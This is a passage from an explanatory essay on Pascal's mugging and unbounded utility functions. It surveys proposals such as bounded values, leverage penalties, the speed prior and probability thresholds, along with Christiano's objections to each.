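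Suppose that n more years of happy life are worth n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. You should then accept the devil's first six swaps, which bring you to a million years with a probability of 99.4 per cent. You should refuse the seventh, even if the devil offered a googolplex of years, because a million years is already worth 0.999 and another 0.1 per cent of risk lowers the expected value by more than any number of extra years could raise it.

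Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes our choices depend on remote events that we can't affect. Suppose the same formula gives the value of n good lives in the whole universe, and you can either create 1,000 for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of creating 3,000. If no other good lives exist, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.45. But if a distant galaxy already contains a million good lives, the total value is so close to the ceiling that the value you add is almost proportional to the number of lives you create, and the gamble is better. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor on value harder to accept than a ceiling, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

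Values can also be unbounded without causing trouble if no program can compute them. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that values a series of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. A series worth n has a weight of roughly 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the expected value is finite. But it is hard to think of anyone who values perceptions this way.

### Changing the prior

One of Christiano's readers argued that unbounded values are harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. The universal prior doesn't make them unlikely enough, so this argument requires a different prior. De Blanc mentions excluding some computable environments. A more popular idea is to give less weight to hypotheses under which you have enormous influence.

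The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a leverage penalty. In a world of N people, only a few can decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that a given person is one of them is on the order of 1/N. The bits of a pointer lower the probability in a similar way. With this penalty, a promise to save N lives has an expected value of about one life, whatever N is.

The penalty has to be combined with the usual penalty for program length. If promises to save 2, 4, 8… lives had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8…, each would add one life to the expected total, and the sum would still be infinite. With both penalties, a promise to save N lives that takes ℓ bits to describe has a probability of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>/N and an expected value of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> lives, and the sum over all promises is at most one life.

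But now it may be impossible to learn that you can do a great deal of good. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger opens a gap in the sky, and the person he is talking to still insists that he can't be telling the truth, because a lifetime of sensory evidence couldn't overcome odds of a googolplex to one. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. If the equations would also let our descendants create a googolplex people, her colleague has to reject them, because today's humans would then have too much influence. A prior has a serious defect if the probability it gives to a physical law depends on how much good we could do with that law.

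The penalty is less troublesome for ordinary large numbers. If the reachable universe could support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life and the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived determine what happens to it, the penalty is about 10<sup>−68</sup>, or 226 bits. Anyone who sees that they are on Earth has enough evidence to overcome that.

Yudkowsky also noticed that someone who applies the penalty consistently will still pay the mugger after seeing the gap in the sky. If the gap is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability rises from 1/N to 10<sup>9</sup>/N, and the expected gain is a billion lives for five dollars. The person pays while still practically certain that the offer is false. Yudkowsky found this suspicious and said he would reconsider his prior if he saw such a gap. He admitted that doing so would be incoherent but thought it acceptable for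 someone with limited computing power. He called the combined penalty his best idea so far and the problem "wide-open".

Christiano's objection is harder to meet. In a discussion of *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, he argues that if one person's decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, a world could also contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who all decide alike. None of them has unusual leverage, so the penalty doesn't apply, but the stakes are just as high. An updateless reasoner counts all the consequences of a policy, so he can't ignore those stakes. He could weight the inhabitants as UDASSA does, but that caps the value of a world, so he has changed his values after all.

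Penalizing computation also changes the prior. In the variant of the speed prior that divides a program's usual weight by its running time, the weight of a world with N people falls by a factor of at least N if simulating each person takes at least one step. The number of people then cancels out, as it does under the combined penalty, without a special rule about influence. This penalty also covers Christiano's crowded worlds.

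Yudkowsky accepted in 2007 that giving less weight to slow worlds would solve the problem, but he doubted that such worlds are less likely. He asked whether he should then believe that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation. The protection also depends on what the reasoner values. A program can print the number 10<sup>100</sup> in a few hundred steps, so for someone who cares about the balance shown on a screen, an enormous outcome carries almost no penalty.

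### Changing the rule for choosing

A reasoner could instead keep his prior and his values but ignore any probability below some threshold. Only finitely many hypotheses can have probabilities above the threshold, so the sums are finite, and he doesn't pay the mugger. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that very small probabilities may violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

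With the universal prior, it also matters when the threshold is applied. In the earlier illustration, our own world had a weight of 2<sup>−400</sup> before any evidence came in, so a reasoner who applied a threshold of one in a quadrillion at the start would discard it. He has to update first to avoid this. An updateless reasoner who applied the threshold would care only about a few very simple worlds, because he never updates.

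Christiano objects that thresholds can reverse a preference when gambles are combined. Suppose you ignore chances below 1 in 1,000, and someone offers you 1 unit in return for a 1-in-800 risk of losing 10,000. You refuse, because the expected result is a loss of 11.5 units. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the deal goes ahead. The risk falls to 1 in 1,600, so you ignore it and accept, even though the toss can only leave you with the deal you refused or no deal.

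Any rule that allows unlimited values must break some principle of this kind, even if there are no unlimited losses. Christiano considers a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/2, and prizes worth 1, 3, 9 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. (He requires only that each prize be more than twice as good as the last.) We can improve every outcome by exchanging it for a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Nothing becomes an even chance of 1, a prize of 1 becomes an even chance of 3, and so on. After these exchanges, the chance of nothing is again 1/2, the chance of 1 is again 1/4, and so on. The result is the same lottery, so if improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, the lottery is better than itself.

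Some people avoid the contradiction by refusing to compare infinitely good gambles. They then have no reason to want an extra dollar in every possible world, or to double the chance of every good outcome. According to Christiano, number systems that include infinite quantities don't remove the contradiction, because the proofs don't rely on ordinary numbers. He thinks it is easiest to give up unbounded values. For people who can't, he suggests giving up probabilities as a description of uncertainty and building another account of preferences to replace them.

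Several of Christiano's readers would rather keep probabilities and consider only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which avoids all the contradictions. He doubts that unbounded values would still mean anything under this restriction, since each decision would have a best possible outcome. And if he might face infinitely many different decisions during his life, then his parents' choice of how to raise him already had infinitely many possible outcomes.
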